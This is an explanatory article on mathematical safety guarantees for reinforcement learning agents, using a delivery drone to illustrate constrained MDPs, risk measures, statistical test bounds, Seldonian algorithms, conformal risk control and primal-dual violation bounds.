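# Mathematical Safety Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning Agents: Risk Bounds, Constraint Satisfaction and Verification

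## What does it mean for a learning agent to satisfy a safety constraint?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for their results. Engineers apply it to robots, power grids, medical dosing and many other control problems. Because a bad trial can do damage in such settings, safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm to the pursuit of reward. A mathematical safety guarantee is a theorem that, under certain assumptions, the agent keeps to its constraints or breaks them with at most a stated probability.

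To prove such a theorem, we must first write the safety requirement as an inequality. This is hard because one English sentence can be translated into several inequalities that classify different behaviour as safe. Consider the requirement that a delivery drone flying in wind must not hit a building. Ryan's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* describes one such collision in Richardson, Texas, and lists earlier accidents involving a cable and a construction crane. Another Amazon drone came down on a garage roof in November 2026, according to Michigan Public's *After drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop, federal regulators are gathering information* (2026).

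### The drone as a Markov decision process

The standard model of the drone's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. A state records the drone's position, velocity, battery charge and the current wind, and an action sets thrust and heading. The next state can be random because of gusts, but its probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include the wind. In this example, one step lasts a second and one flight, or episode, lasts $T = 600$ steps.

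A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, given what has happened so far. The reward $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state $s$ and action $a$, such as a bonus for delivering the parcel and a small deduction for every second in the air. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

We represent safety with a second number, the cost $c(s,a)$. Suppose the operator draws a one-metre buffer around every building and treats each state inside it as unsafe, so that a drone that stays out of the buffer never hits a wall. The cost is 1 for each second in the buffer and 0 otherwise, so the total cost of a flight is its number of unsafe steps, $N$, each of which counts as one violation.

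A constrained MDP (CMDP) combines the two numbers. The agent maximises expected total reward while the expected total of each cost stays under a limit:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_i \ \text{ for every cost } i.$$

The drone might have one cost for the buffer, one for leaving its altitude corridor and one for running the battery low; together these requirements form its constraint set. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) credits the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 book, which also showed that the best policy in a finite CMDP may have to randomise. For example, suppose a short route down a narrow street has expected cost 0.2, a detour has cost 0, and the limit is 0.1. A drone that chooses between the routes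 with equal probability meets the limit exactly and saves time on about half its flights. Randomising does not make the flights down the street any safer, because their expected cost is still 0.2.

An agent must also plan ahead to stay out of unsafe states. A drone three metres from a wall and closing at fifteen metres per second is not yet in the buffer, but no policy can stop it in time. The safe set therefore contains only the states from which some policy can keep meeting the constraints, with certainty or within an accepted level of risk. Confusingly, many papers also use "safe set" for the larger set of permitted states.

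### The main kinds of constraint

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identify seven common formulations of a safety constraint. Among the most popular is the limit on expected total cost used in constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), largely because cost has the same mathematical form as reward. An algorithm can therefore subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and apply ordinary reinforcement learning. But the limit applies only to an average. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy can satisfy it while committing violations in every episode, as long as their average total cost stays under the threshold.

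A limit on the **probability of any violation in an episode** is closer to what most people mean by a safe drone:

$$\Pr\big(s_t \text{ is unsafe for some } t < T\big) \le p.$$

The risk limit is $p$. An episode counts as a failure whether it has one violating step or fifty.

A **limit at every step** requires $\mathbb{E}[c(s_t,a_t)] \le d_t$ for each $t$. If the cost is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, $d_t$ caps the probability of being in the buffer at step $t$. The agent can no longer use its whole allowance of unsafe steps on one street crossing, and the operator can lower $d_t$ for the seconds around landing.

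**Almost-sure safety** means that the constraint holds with probability 1. The constraint can apply to each step, $\Pr(c(s_t,a_t) \le d) = 1$ for every $t$, or to the total, $\Pr(\sum_t c(s_t,a_t) \le d) = 1$. Wachi and colleagues show how to turn a cumulative limit into a per-step one by adding the remaining budget to the state and requiring that $c(s_t,a_t)$ never exceed it. Almost-sure safety can be impossible to achieve. If the model uses a normal distribution for gusts, which has no upper bound, there is always some chance of a gust strong enough to push the drone into a wall, so no policy that flies near buildings is almost surely safe. Proofs of almost-sure safety therefore have to assume a maximum wind strength.

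**Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst cases. For a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes and a total cost $C$ per episode,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du \le d,$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of episodes do not exceed. In the estimator that Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use, one flies 100 test episodes, sorts them by cost and averages the ten costliest to get $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$. The subscript needs checking in every paper. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) follows the opposite convention, in which CVaR at level $\alpha$ averages the worst $1-\alpha$ of episodes.

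A policy can satisfy one of these constraints and violate another. For example, compare a policy X that has ten violations in 1% of flights and none in the rest with a policy Y that has one violation in 10% of flights and none in the rest.

| Measure | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Expected violations per flight | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of any violation | 1% | 10% |
| Average over the worst 1% of flights | 10 | 1 |
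| Average over the worst 10% of flights | 1 | 1 |

A limit on expected cost does not distinguish X from Y. A risk limit of 5% admits X and excludes Y, while a limit of 5 on the average cost over the worst 1% of flights (CVaR at the 1% level) admits Y and excludes X. At the 10% level, CVaR no longer distinguishes them. The right constraint depends on the harm. Y is ten times worse if a single second in the buffer may destroy the drone, but X is worse if only long incursions are harmful.

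The gap between average and tail costs also appears in trained agents. Tetteh and Fleming tested constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an algorithm designed to keep expected cost within a limit, on a simulated navigation task with a cost budget of 25. Its mean cost was 19, within the budget, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139.

Some relations between the measures hold for every policy. Costs are never negative, so the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes cannot contribute more than the whole expected cost. Therefore $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \mathbb{E}[C]/\alpha$, an inequality that appears in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026). Policy X attains this bound, with a CVaR of $0.1/0.01 = 10$. A CVaR limit also bounds how often costs are high. If $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$, then at most a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes can cost more than $d$, because the smallest cost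 in the worst fraction $\alpha$ is at most the average of that fraction.

### From expected cost to the chance of a violation

Algorithms for expected cost are plentiful, and people usually want a limit on the probability of a violation. When the cost counts unsafe steps, a short argument leads from one to the other. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so

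$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Pr(s_t \text{ is unsafe}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[N].$$

A policy with at most 0.01 expected violations per flight therefore violates the constraint in at most 1% of flights. This bound is informative only when the limit is below 1. A limit of 25 expected unsafe steps gives a bound of 25, which every probability already satisfies.

Since $\mathbb{E}[N] = \Pr(N\ge1)\cdot\mathbb{E}[N \mid N \ge 1]$, the bound equals the true risk multiplied by the average number of violations in flights that have any. For policy Y that average is 1, so the bound is exact. For policy X it is 10, so an operator who enforced a 5% risk limit through expected cost would reject a policy whose true risk is 1%.

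Chen and colleagues limit the expected share of unsafe steps in a flight. They show that keeping this share at or below $p/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps in the flight, is enough to guarantee the risk limit $p$. Meeting the risk limit guarantees only that the share is at most $p$, which is $T$ times weaker, because a policy that rarely errs may spend the whole flight in the buffer when it does. They also show that the stricter limit sacrifices at most about $\lambda p$ in reward, where $\lambda$ is the rate at which the best attainable reward rises as the limit on the share is relaxed. This bound assumes that the agent can represent any policy.

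The operator can remove the looseness by charging the cost only on the first entry into the buffer, or by ending the flight there. $N$ is then 0 or 1, and its expectation is the violation probability itself. Discounting spoils this equality. Many algorithms multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that later costs weigh less. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a collision in the 500th second has less than 1% of the weight of a collision at take-off. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate what remains of the guarantee when one discounts the count of unsafe steps and scales its limit to match. The bound on the violation probability grows from $p$ to $p\,\kappa$, where

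$$\kappa = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-k}.$$

For a 600-step flight at $\gamma = 0.99$, $\kappa$ is about 68, so a nominal 1% limit guarantees only 68%. Dividing the limit by $\kappa$ restores the guarantee and makes the policy more cautious. Mestres and colleagues discounted anyway, because it worked better in practice. They also report that training directly on the probability of a violation tended to stall, possibly because one yes-or-no result per episode gives the algorithm little to learn from.

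### How risk accumulates

A small risk per step says little until one knows the number of steps. Suppose the drone has a chance $q$ of a violation in each second, whatever has happened before. The chance of at least one violation in $n$ seconds is then

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q$ at 1 in 10,000, this is 5.8% for a ten-minute flight and 63% for 10,000 seconds of flying, which is less than three hours.

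The words "whatever has happened before" matter because a per-second risk alone does not determine the risk over a whole run. Suppose each second, taken by itself, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe, and a run lasts 10,000 seconds. If one run in 10,000 is unsafe from start to finish and the rest are entirely safe, the chance of any violation in a run is 0.01%. If every run has exactly one unsafe second, at a random moment, the chance is 100%. Gusts come in clusters, so the risk for a real drone lies somewhere between.

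The same arithmetic applies to fleets. Michigan Public reports that Amazon's drones deliver almost 6,000 packages a day. If each package is one flight, a violation probability of 1 in 10,000 per flight means about 219 violations a year. An operator who wanted no more than one a year on average would need a risk limit near 1 in 2 million per flight, or less than 1 in a billion per second. Anyone setting a risk limit therefore has to specify the period it covers, such as a step, a flight or a year of flights.

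### Risk limit, confidence and the moment at which safety begins

Learning about the wind from data adds a second source of chance, because the data may be unrepresentative. A drone tested in an unusually calm month will look safer than it is. A guarantee drawn from data therefore has two numbers. The risk limit $p$ bounds the probability, over the gusts in future flights, that a flight enters the buffer. The confidence $1-\delta$ is the probability, over the data collected, that the claimed bound is correct. The guarantee "With 95% confidence, at most 1% of flights enter the buffer" has $p = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

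The risk limit and the confidence are easy to confuse, partly because the notation varies. Chen and colleagues write $\delta$ for the risk limit, while others use it for the confidence. For a single flight the two can be combined, since the probability of a violation, taking into account the randomness of both the data and the wind, is at most $p + \delta$. Over a fleet they have different effects. Wind varies from flight to flight, so over many flights the fraction with violations settles near the true rate. An error in the bound, however, affects every flight at once. In the 5% of cases where the bound is wrong, the true rate could be 2% or 50%, and the guarantee does not limit it.

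*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes algorithms that ensure safety only at convergence, when learning has finished, from those that ensure it throughout learning. The paper requires the policy $\pi_n$ used in episode $n$ to satisfy the expected-cost limit for every $n$. If a drone needs 5,000 flights to learn its task, a guarantee for only the final policy allows it to crash on all of them, which is acceptable only in a simulator. A guarantee that holds throughout learning can still allow accidents. If every policy along the way has a violation probability of exactly 1% per flight, the operator should expect about 50 flights with violations.

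Both distinctions appear in a theorem by Mestres and colleagues, whose algorithm improves a policy through repeated small updates. Each update uses estimates from a fresh batch of sampled episodes, and these estimates may be misleading with probability up to $\delta$. If the initial policy is safe, then with probability at least $1-K\delta$, every policy in a run of $K$ updates exceeds its limit by no more than a fixed margin. The margin shrinks as the batches grow and as the bias in the estimates falls. To keep 90% confidence over 1,000 updates, $\delta$ can be at most 1 in 10,000.

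### The form of a guarantee

No amount of data removes the need for assumptions. Any finite record of flights is compatible with a world in which the next untried manoeuvre sends the drone into a wall, and Vignola and colleagues accordingly note that no policy can earn a certificate without some structural assumption about the dynamics. They assume a prior model of the drone whose error has a known bound, and at least one policy that stays under the cost limit with room to spare in every world the model allows. (The largest such margin that any policy achieves in the true CMDP is its Slater constant, which affects how fast an agent can learn safely.)

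Every guarantee therefore has the form "if these assumptions hold, then this bound holds". For the drone, the guarantee might be that if gusts stay below 15 metres per second and follow the same distribution as in the test data, and if the position sensor errs by less than half a metre, then with 95% confidence the policy enters the buffer in at most 1% of ten-minute flights. A proof shows that the bound follows from the assumptions, but checking whether gusts stay below 15 metres per second requires meteorological data.

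A policy can behave safely in a paper's experiments without being covered by the paper's theorems. Mestres and colleagues put a trained policy on a Crazyflie, a small research drone, and it avoided approaching obstacles while staying inside its arena. They acknowledge that their experiments did not meet some assumptions of their theorems, including the required number of sampled episodes and the limit on each update's size. The flights are evidence about that drone in that arena, but the theorem's bound does not apply to them.

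## How much risk can be ruled out by testing a finished policy?

The simplest way to bound an agent's risk is to freeze the policy after training and test it. The only requirements are that the test flights are independent of one another and come from the same distribution as the flights to which the bound will apply. The operator doesn't need a model of the drone or the wind.

### Tests without a failure

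Let $q$ be the unknown probability that a flight enters the buffer. The probability that $n$ independent flights all stay out of it is $(1-q)^n$, which falls as $q$ rises and equals $\delta$ when $q = 1-\delta^{1/n}$. If the true $q$ is larger than that, a clean run of $n$ flights has a probability below $\delta$. An operator who sees a clean run and concludes that

$$q \le 1-\delta^{1/n}$$

is therefore wrong with probability at most $\delta$, whatever $q$ is.

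After $n$ flights without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability at 95% confidence is close to $3/n$. Ruling out a failure probability above 1% therefore takes 299 such flights, and ruling out one above 1 in a million takes about 3 million. At its current rate of deliveries, Amazon would need about three years without a violation to show that its drones average at most one violation a year. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes 2.3 times as many flights, while lowering the risk limit tenfold takes ten times as many.

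### When failures occur

If $k$ of the $n$ flights fail, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the failure probability $\bar q$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have probability $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,\bar q^{\,i}(1-\bar q)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

Setting $k=0$ gives the earlier formula. For a two-sided interval, the upper end uses $\delta/2$ in place of $\delta$, and the lower end is the failure probability at which $k$ or more failures would occur with probability $\delta/2$. Three failures in 300 flights give a 95% interval from 0.2% to 2.9%. According to *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023), no bound can improve on the one-sided version unless it also uses a random number drawn independently of the tests.

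Each failure during testing increases the number of episodes needed to bound a policy's failure rate. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many episodes it takes to show, with 90% confidence, that a policy fails at most 5% of the time. It takes 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 184 with five and 2,275 with a hundred.

They also suggest extending a test only while the early results look promising. This saves episodes but weakens the guarantee, because the formula assumes that $n$ was fixed in advance. A policy with a true failure rate just over 5% has a 10% chance of passing the 45-episode test. If the operator extends the test to 77 episodes after a single failure, the chance of passing at either stage is 14.5%. To keep 90% confidence, the operator has to divide the 10% error allowance between the stages.

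GS and colleagues applied the bound to policies from four training algorithms on three simulated tasks, with 10,000 episodes per test condition. An episode failed if the agent did not complete the task or its total cost exceeded 100. On a driving task, they rejected a policy that failed in 4.6% of episodes because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1%, above the 5% limit.

The verdict also depends on what counts as a failure. The rejected policy came from TRPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that had trained its policies to keep average cost under 25. When GS and colleagues lowered the failure threshold from 100 to 25 on a navigation task with small disturbances, the average bound for that algorithm's policy rose from 3.3% to 47.5%.

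### Bounded costs

For a total cost $C$ between 0 and $b$, Hoeffding's inequality states that the average $\bar C$ of $n$ independent episodes falls short of the expected cost by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/b^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, with confidence $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le \bar C + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

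The bound from Hoeffding's inequality can be loose because it uses only the range of possible costs, not how often high costs occur. In one test by GS and colleagues, the average cost over 10,000 episodes was 29.3 and the bound was 44.3. The gap is this large because an episode could cost 1,000, even if the policy rarely comes near that. For yes-or-no failures, showing that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 15,000 episodes without a failure using Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 299 using the exact formula. The same inequality also gives intervals on unknown transition probabilities for each state and action.

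### Choosing among several policies

Suppose a developer has 20 candidate policies, each of which fails in just over 1% of flights. Each has nearly a 5% chance of completing 299 test flights without failing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one candidate does so is about 64%, and the developer would then wrongly conclude that that candidate fails in at most 1% of flights.

The standard Bonferroni correction divides the error allowance $\delta$ by the number of candidates $\ell$. By the union bound, 20 bounds that are each wrong with probability at most $0.05/20$ are all correct with probability at least 95%, even if every policy faces the same recorded winds. Each candidate then needs 597 clean flights for the 1% bound. For a small risk limit $p$, the number required is about $\ln(\ell/\delta)/p$, so even 1,000 candidates need only 986 clean flights each.

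This correction determined the result of the driving test above. GS and colleagues had divided their 10% allowance across nine noise conditions. Without the division, the bound would have been about 4.9%, and the policy would have passed.

A developer can often save flights by using one set to choose a policy and then testing only that policy on 299 new ones. The bound then applies however many policies the developer considered, because the new flights were not used to make the choice.

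### Testing a policy on another policy's data

Testing a dangerous policy 299 times gives it 299 chances to crash. Importance weighting avoids this by reusing flights that an older policy $\beta$ has already made. Each recorded cost is multiplied by the ratio between the probability of that flight under the new policy $\pi$ and its probability under $\beta$:

$$\hat C = C \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

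The gust probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel and the estimate doesn't require a wind model. The average of $\hat C$ over flights by $\beta$ equals the expected cost of $\pi$, provided that $\beta$ has some chance of taking every action that $\pi$ might take. If $\pi$ sometimes flies under bridges and $\beta$ never does, the data contain no flights from which to estimate the cost of doing so.

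The drawback is that the variance of the weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose that at each step $\beta$ turns left or right with equal probability, while $\pi$ turns left 60% of the time. The ratio is then 1.2 for a left turn and 0.8 for a right turn. Its average is 1, but the average of its square is 1.04. The average squared weight is therefore $1.04^{20}$, or about 2.2, over 20 steps, and about 17 billion over a 600-step flight. Nearly all 600-step flights have weights close to zero, and a few extremely rare ones dominate the average. A popular remedy is to weight each step's reward only by the ratios up to that step, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that this does not always reduce the variance.

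*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives results for a 20-step task in which a car must climb a hill. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the weighted average return from 100,000 episodes was 0.191. The largest weighted return observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion, so Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000.

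The paper's own method gave a lower bound of 0.154. It caps each weighted return at a threshold, which can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. It uses a small part of the data to set the threshold and the rest to compute the bound. The method can be applied to safety by giving each flight a return of 1 if it has no violation and 0 otherwise. But 0.154 is a fifth below the estimate, and someone who wants to show that 99% of flights are safe needs a bound within 1% of the estimate.

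### Algorithms that may decline to return a policy

In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Philip Thomas and colleagues build the safety test into the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user supplies a function $g$ that is positive when a policy is unsafe, and the algorithm, given random data $D$, must return a policy $a(D)$ such that

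$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

A common design has three steps, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) carries over to language models:

1. Split the data into a part for selection and a part for testing.
2. Use the first part to find a promising candidate.
3. Use the second part to compute an upper bound on $g$ for that candidate. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero, and otherwise report "No Solution Found".

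The algorithm makes an error only if it returns an unsafe policy, so declining to return one always counts as safe. The guarantee therefore doesn't limit the share of returned policies that are unsafe. If the search step produced only unsafe candidates, the test would let through at most 5% of them, but every policy the user received would be unsafe. Users also lose the guarantee if they respond to "No Solution Found" by retrying repeatedly with the same test data.

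*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017), a preprint of this work, tests the idea on simulated diabetes treatment. A policy sets the insulin dose before each meal, and a new policy must not cause more dangerously low blood sugar than the current one. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm often proposed policies that broke this constraint, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy in 200 trials, and it found improvements with three to six months of data.

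Unlike the three-step design, that algorithm received a short list of candidates and tested them all on the same data with a Bonferroni correction. It also used Student's t-test, which treats the average as normally distributed, so its guarantee is only approximate. According to the preprint, strictly valid bounds often require impractical amounts of data.

*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of bound on tasks where an agent must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. On a small coordination task, a method that skipped the safety test chose an unreliable policy 10–25% of the time, while the tested versions never did. On a version of blackjack, the t-test occasionally accepted a bad policy when data were scarce, but the strict bound did not. Both needed about 5,000 episodes in blackjack before they began to return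 policies. The method assumes that the teammates behave as they did when the data were collected.

### Conformal risk control

Many controllers have a setting that makes them more or less cautious. Suppose the drone operator cancels flights when the forecast wind exceeds some threshold, and wants to choose the threshold from past flights. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method for such choices. Let $\lambda$ measure caution and let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss that case $i$ would have had at that setting. Here the loss is 1 if the flight would have taken off and violated the constraint, and 0 otherwise. The loss must never rise as $\lambda$ rises, and it must have a known maximum $B$. The method chooses the least cautious setting $\hat\lambda$ that satisfies

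$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda) + B\Big) \le \alpha,$$

and the theorem is that the expected loss in the next case is at most $\alpha$.

The proof compares $\hat\lambda$ with an ideal setting $\lambda'$, the least cautious one at which the average loss over all $n+1$ cases, including the future one, is at most $\alpha$. The future case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss at $\lambda'$ is at most $\alpha$. Computing $\lambda'$ requires the unknown future loss, so the method uses the maximum loss $B$ in its place to choose $\hat\lambda$. This makes $\hat\lambda$ at least as cautious as $\lambda'$. More caution never increases the loss, so the expected future loss at $\hat\lambda$ is also at most $\alpha$.

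With 999 past flights and $\alpha = 1\%$, the operator can pick the highest wind threshold at which at most nine of those flights would have taken off and violated the constraint. With 99 past flights, the threshold must exclude every violation. The method can work with 99 flights, about a third of the 299 needed for the earlier 1% bound, because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the average risk over both the past data and the next case, but does not give 95% confidence in the particular threshold chosen. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to limit the average share of tumour pixels that an image model misses to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

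The proof uses exchangeability to conclude that the future case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies the method to controllers, defines cases as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same in any order. This holds for flights drawn at random from the same year, but it fails when a threshold is calibrated in a calm June and used in a stormy November, or when the cases are successive seconds of one flight. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that violate the assumption.

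The loss must also not increase as the setting becomes more cautious. If the setting were the drone's distance from the nearest building on its left, a larger value could make it hit a building on its right. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) develops guarantees for such cases.

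### Using test results to generate new scenarios

A developer cannot tell from a failure rate alone where a policy is weak. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use test episodes to locate doubtful states and then train on them. They first trained policies for two simulated tasks, a four-legged walker (Ant) and a cart that balances a pole (CartPole), for 100,000 episodes each. They then recorded 1,000 episodes per policy and labelled each episode as safe or unsafe. After compressing the states into a few numbers with a neural network, they fitted one boundary around a strict estimate of the safe region and another around a lenient estimate, and treated states between the two as doubtful. Finally, they trained for another 100,000 episodes from starting points likely to lead to doubtful states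 and computed the bounds again.

| Training | Ant: bounds on violation probability | CartPole: bounds on violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 11–41% | 21–48% |
| Second phase, ordinary training | 20–45% | 21–43% |
| Second phase, adversarial curriculum | 9–24% | 10–19% |
| Second phase, generated scenarios | 9–18% | 10–15% |

The theorem behind these bounds extends the Clopper–Pearson formula. If a boundary has $d$ adjustable parameters and $k$ of the $N$ episodes violate the constraint, the bound $\varepsilon$ on the violation probability solves

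$$\binom{k+d-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} = \delta.$$

When $d=1$, this is the Clopper–Pearson bound. Extra parameters act like extra failures, which compensates for fitting the boundary to the same episodes used to test it.

However, Prashant and Easwaran compute their figures with a shorter formula that gives lower risks than the theorem. For $d=1$ and no violations, it gives a risk of zero for any number of episodes, whereas the theorem gives 0.69% for 1,000 episodes at $\delta = 0.001$, the values used in the experiments. The table is therefore better evidence about which training method works best than about the true risk. Even if the figures are right, an upper limit of 15% would be far too high for a delivery drone.

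### Other conditions and later learning

All these bounds apply only to the conditions of the test. On the navigation task, GS and colleagues found that the TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed in 2.9% of episodes, with an upper bound of 3.3%. When they added random noise scaled to 5% of each sensor's range, it failed in 38.9%. In most of the new failures, the policy did not reach the goal, but the share of episodes over the cost limit also rose, from 2.1% to 11.2%. Noise of the same relative size in the motors made almost no difference. The original 10,000 episodes did not indicate which disturbance would matter. Testing under several noise levels helps, but the resulting bounds cover only the levels tested, not those in between.

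A bound also applies only to the policy tested, so further learning invalidates it. If the update is small, a weaker bound still holds. Suppose that in every state the old and new policies can be made to choose the same action except with probability at most $\eta$. Over $T$ steps they behave identically except with probability at most $T\eta$, so the failure probability rises by at most $T\eta$. For a 600-step flight with $\eta$ at 1 in 100,000, a bound of 1% becomes 1.6%. With $\eta$ at 1 in 1,000, it becomes 61%. An agent that keeps learning therefore needs new tests after each substantial update, or a different argument about how learning changes its risk.

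## How is constraint violation bounded while the agent is still learning?

An agent in training may use a different policy in every episode, and nobody can do hundreds of test runs for each one. Researchers instead bound the total constraint violation across all these policies. Such bounds are possible because each visit to a state improves the agent's estimate of what happens there, so it cannot keep misjudging the same danger indefinitely.

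### Regret and two measures of violation

Suppose training lasts $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, where $H$ is 600 for the drone. Let $V_r^\pi$ be the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ in one episode and $V_c^\pi$ its expected total cost, which should not exceed a limit $b$. If the agent uses policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, its regret is the reward it loses by not using the best policy within the limit, $\pi^*$, from the start:

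$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\pi_k}\big).$$

There are two ways to add up violations. Net violation lets policies below the limit cancel the excess of policies above it, while positive violation counts only the excesses:

$$\text{Net}(K)=\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_c^{\pi_k}-b\big)\Big]_+,\qquad \text{Pos}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V_c^{\pi_k}-b\big]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

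Suppose the limit is two expected unsafe seconds per flight, and the policies used on two flights have expected costs of four and zero. The excesses are 2 and −2, so the net violation is 0 and the positive violation is 2. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends the example to $K$ episodes. If half the policies exceed the limit by 1 and half stay below it by 1, the net violation is still 0, but the positive violation is $K/2$.

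Positive violation is usually the better measure of harm, because a careful second flight does not undo a collision on the first. Net violation suits costs that average out, such as energy use. Regret has the same weakness as net violation, because a policy that breaks the limit can earn more than $\pi^*$ and so offset the losses of other episodes. Some papers therefore count only the positive shortfalls in reward as well.

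Both measures use expected cost, so some flights may have entered the buffer even when the positive violation is zero. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) applies the stricter limit at every step and adds up the positive excesses along the agent's path.

Most results in this field bound the total constraint violation over $K$ episodes by a quantity that grows as $\sqrt K$. The bound on the average violation per episode therefore falls as $1/\sqrt K$, so it halves when the number of episodes quadruples.

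### A primal-dual algorithm

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, analyse an algorithm for finite models, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. The agent knows the reward and cost of each action in each state but not the transition probabilities. In every episode it goes through these steps:

1. Estimate the transitions. The agent counts how often each action in each state led to each next state and uses the observed fractions as its model. It rebuilds the model only when the number of visits to some combination of state, action and step has doubled.
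2. Allow for uncertainty. The agent adds a bonus to the reward of each action and subtracts a bonus from its cost. After $N$ visits since the last rebuild, the bonus is
$$c_1\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\cdot\log(1/\delta')}{N}}+c_2\,\frac{H\log(1/\delta')}{N},$$
where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the predicted future total and $\delta'$ is a small fraction of the permitted error probability $\delta$.
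3. Shift the limit. The agent replaces $b$ with $b'$. It uses $b'=b+\tau$ if the final policy may slightly exceed the limit, and $b'=b-\Delta$ if it may not.
4. Put a price on cost. With a price $\lambda$ per unit of cost, the agent finds the policy that maximises estimated reward minus $\lambda$ times estimated cost. This is an ordinary MDP without constraints, which the agent can solve by working backwards from the last step.
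5. Update the price. If the policy's estimated cost is above $b'$, the price rises in proportion to the excess, and if it is below, the price falls. The agent repeats the last two steps many times on the computer.
6. Act. The agent picks one of the resulting policies at random, follows it for an episode and adds the new transitions to its counts.

The price is a Lagrange multiplier, and the problem that the agent solves is

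$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\;\hat V_r^{\pi}-\lambda\big(\hat V_c^{\pi}-b'\big),$$

where the hats mark estimates that include the bonuses. The policy is the primal variable and the price is the dual variable, hence the name "primal-dual". Many deep reinforcement learning methods adjust a price in the same way while they train a neural network, but these proofs do not cover them.

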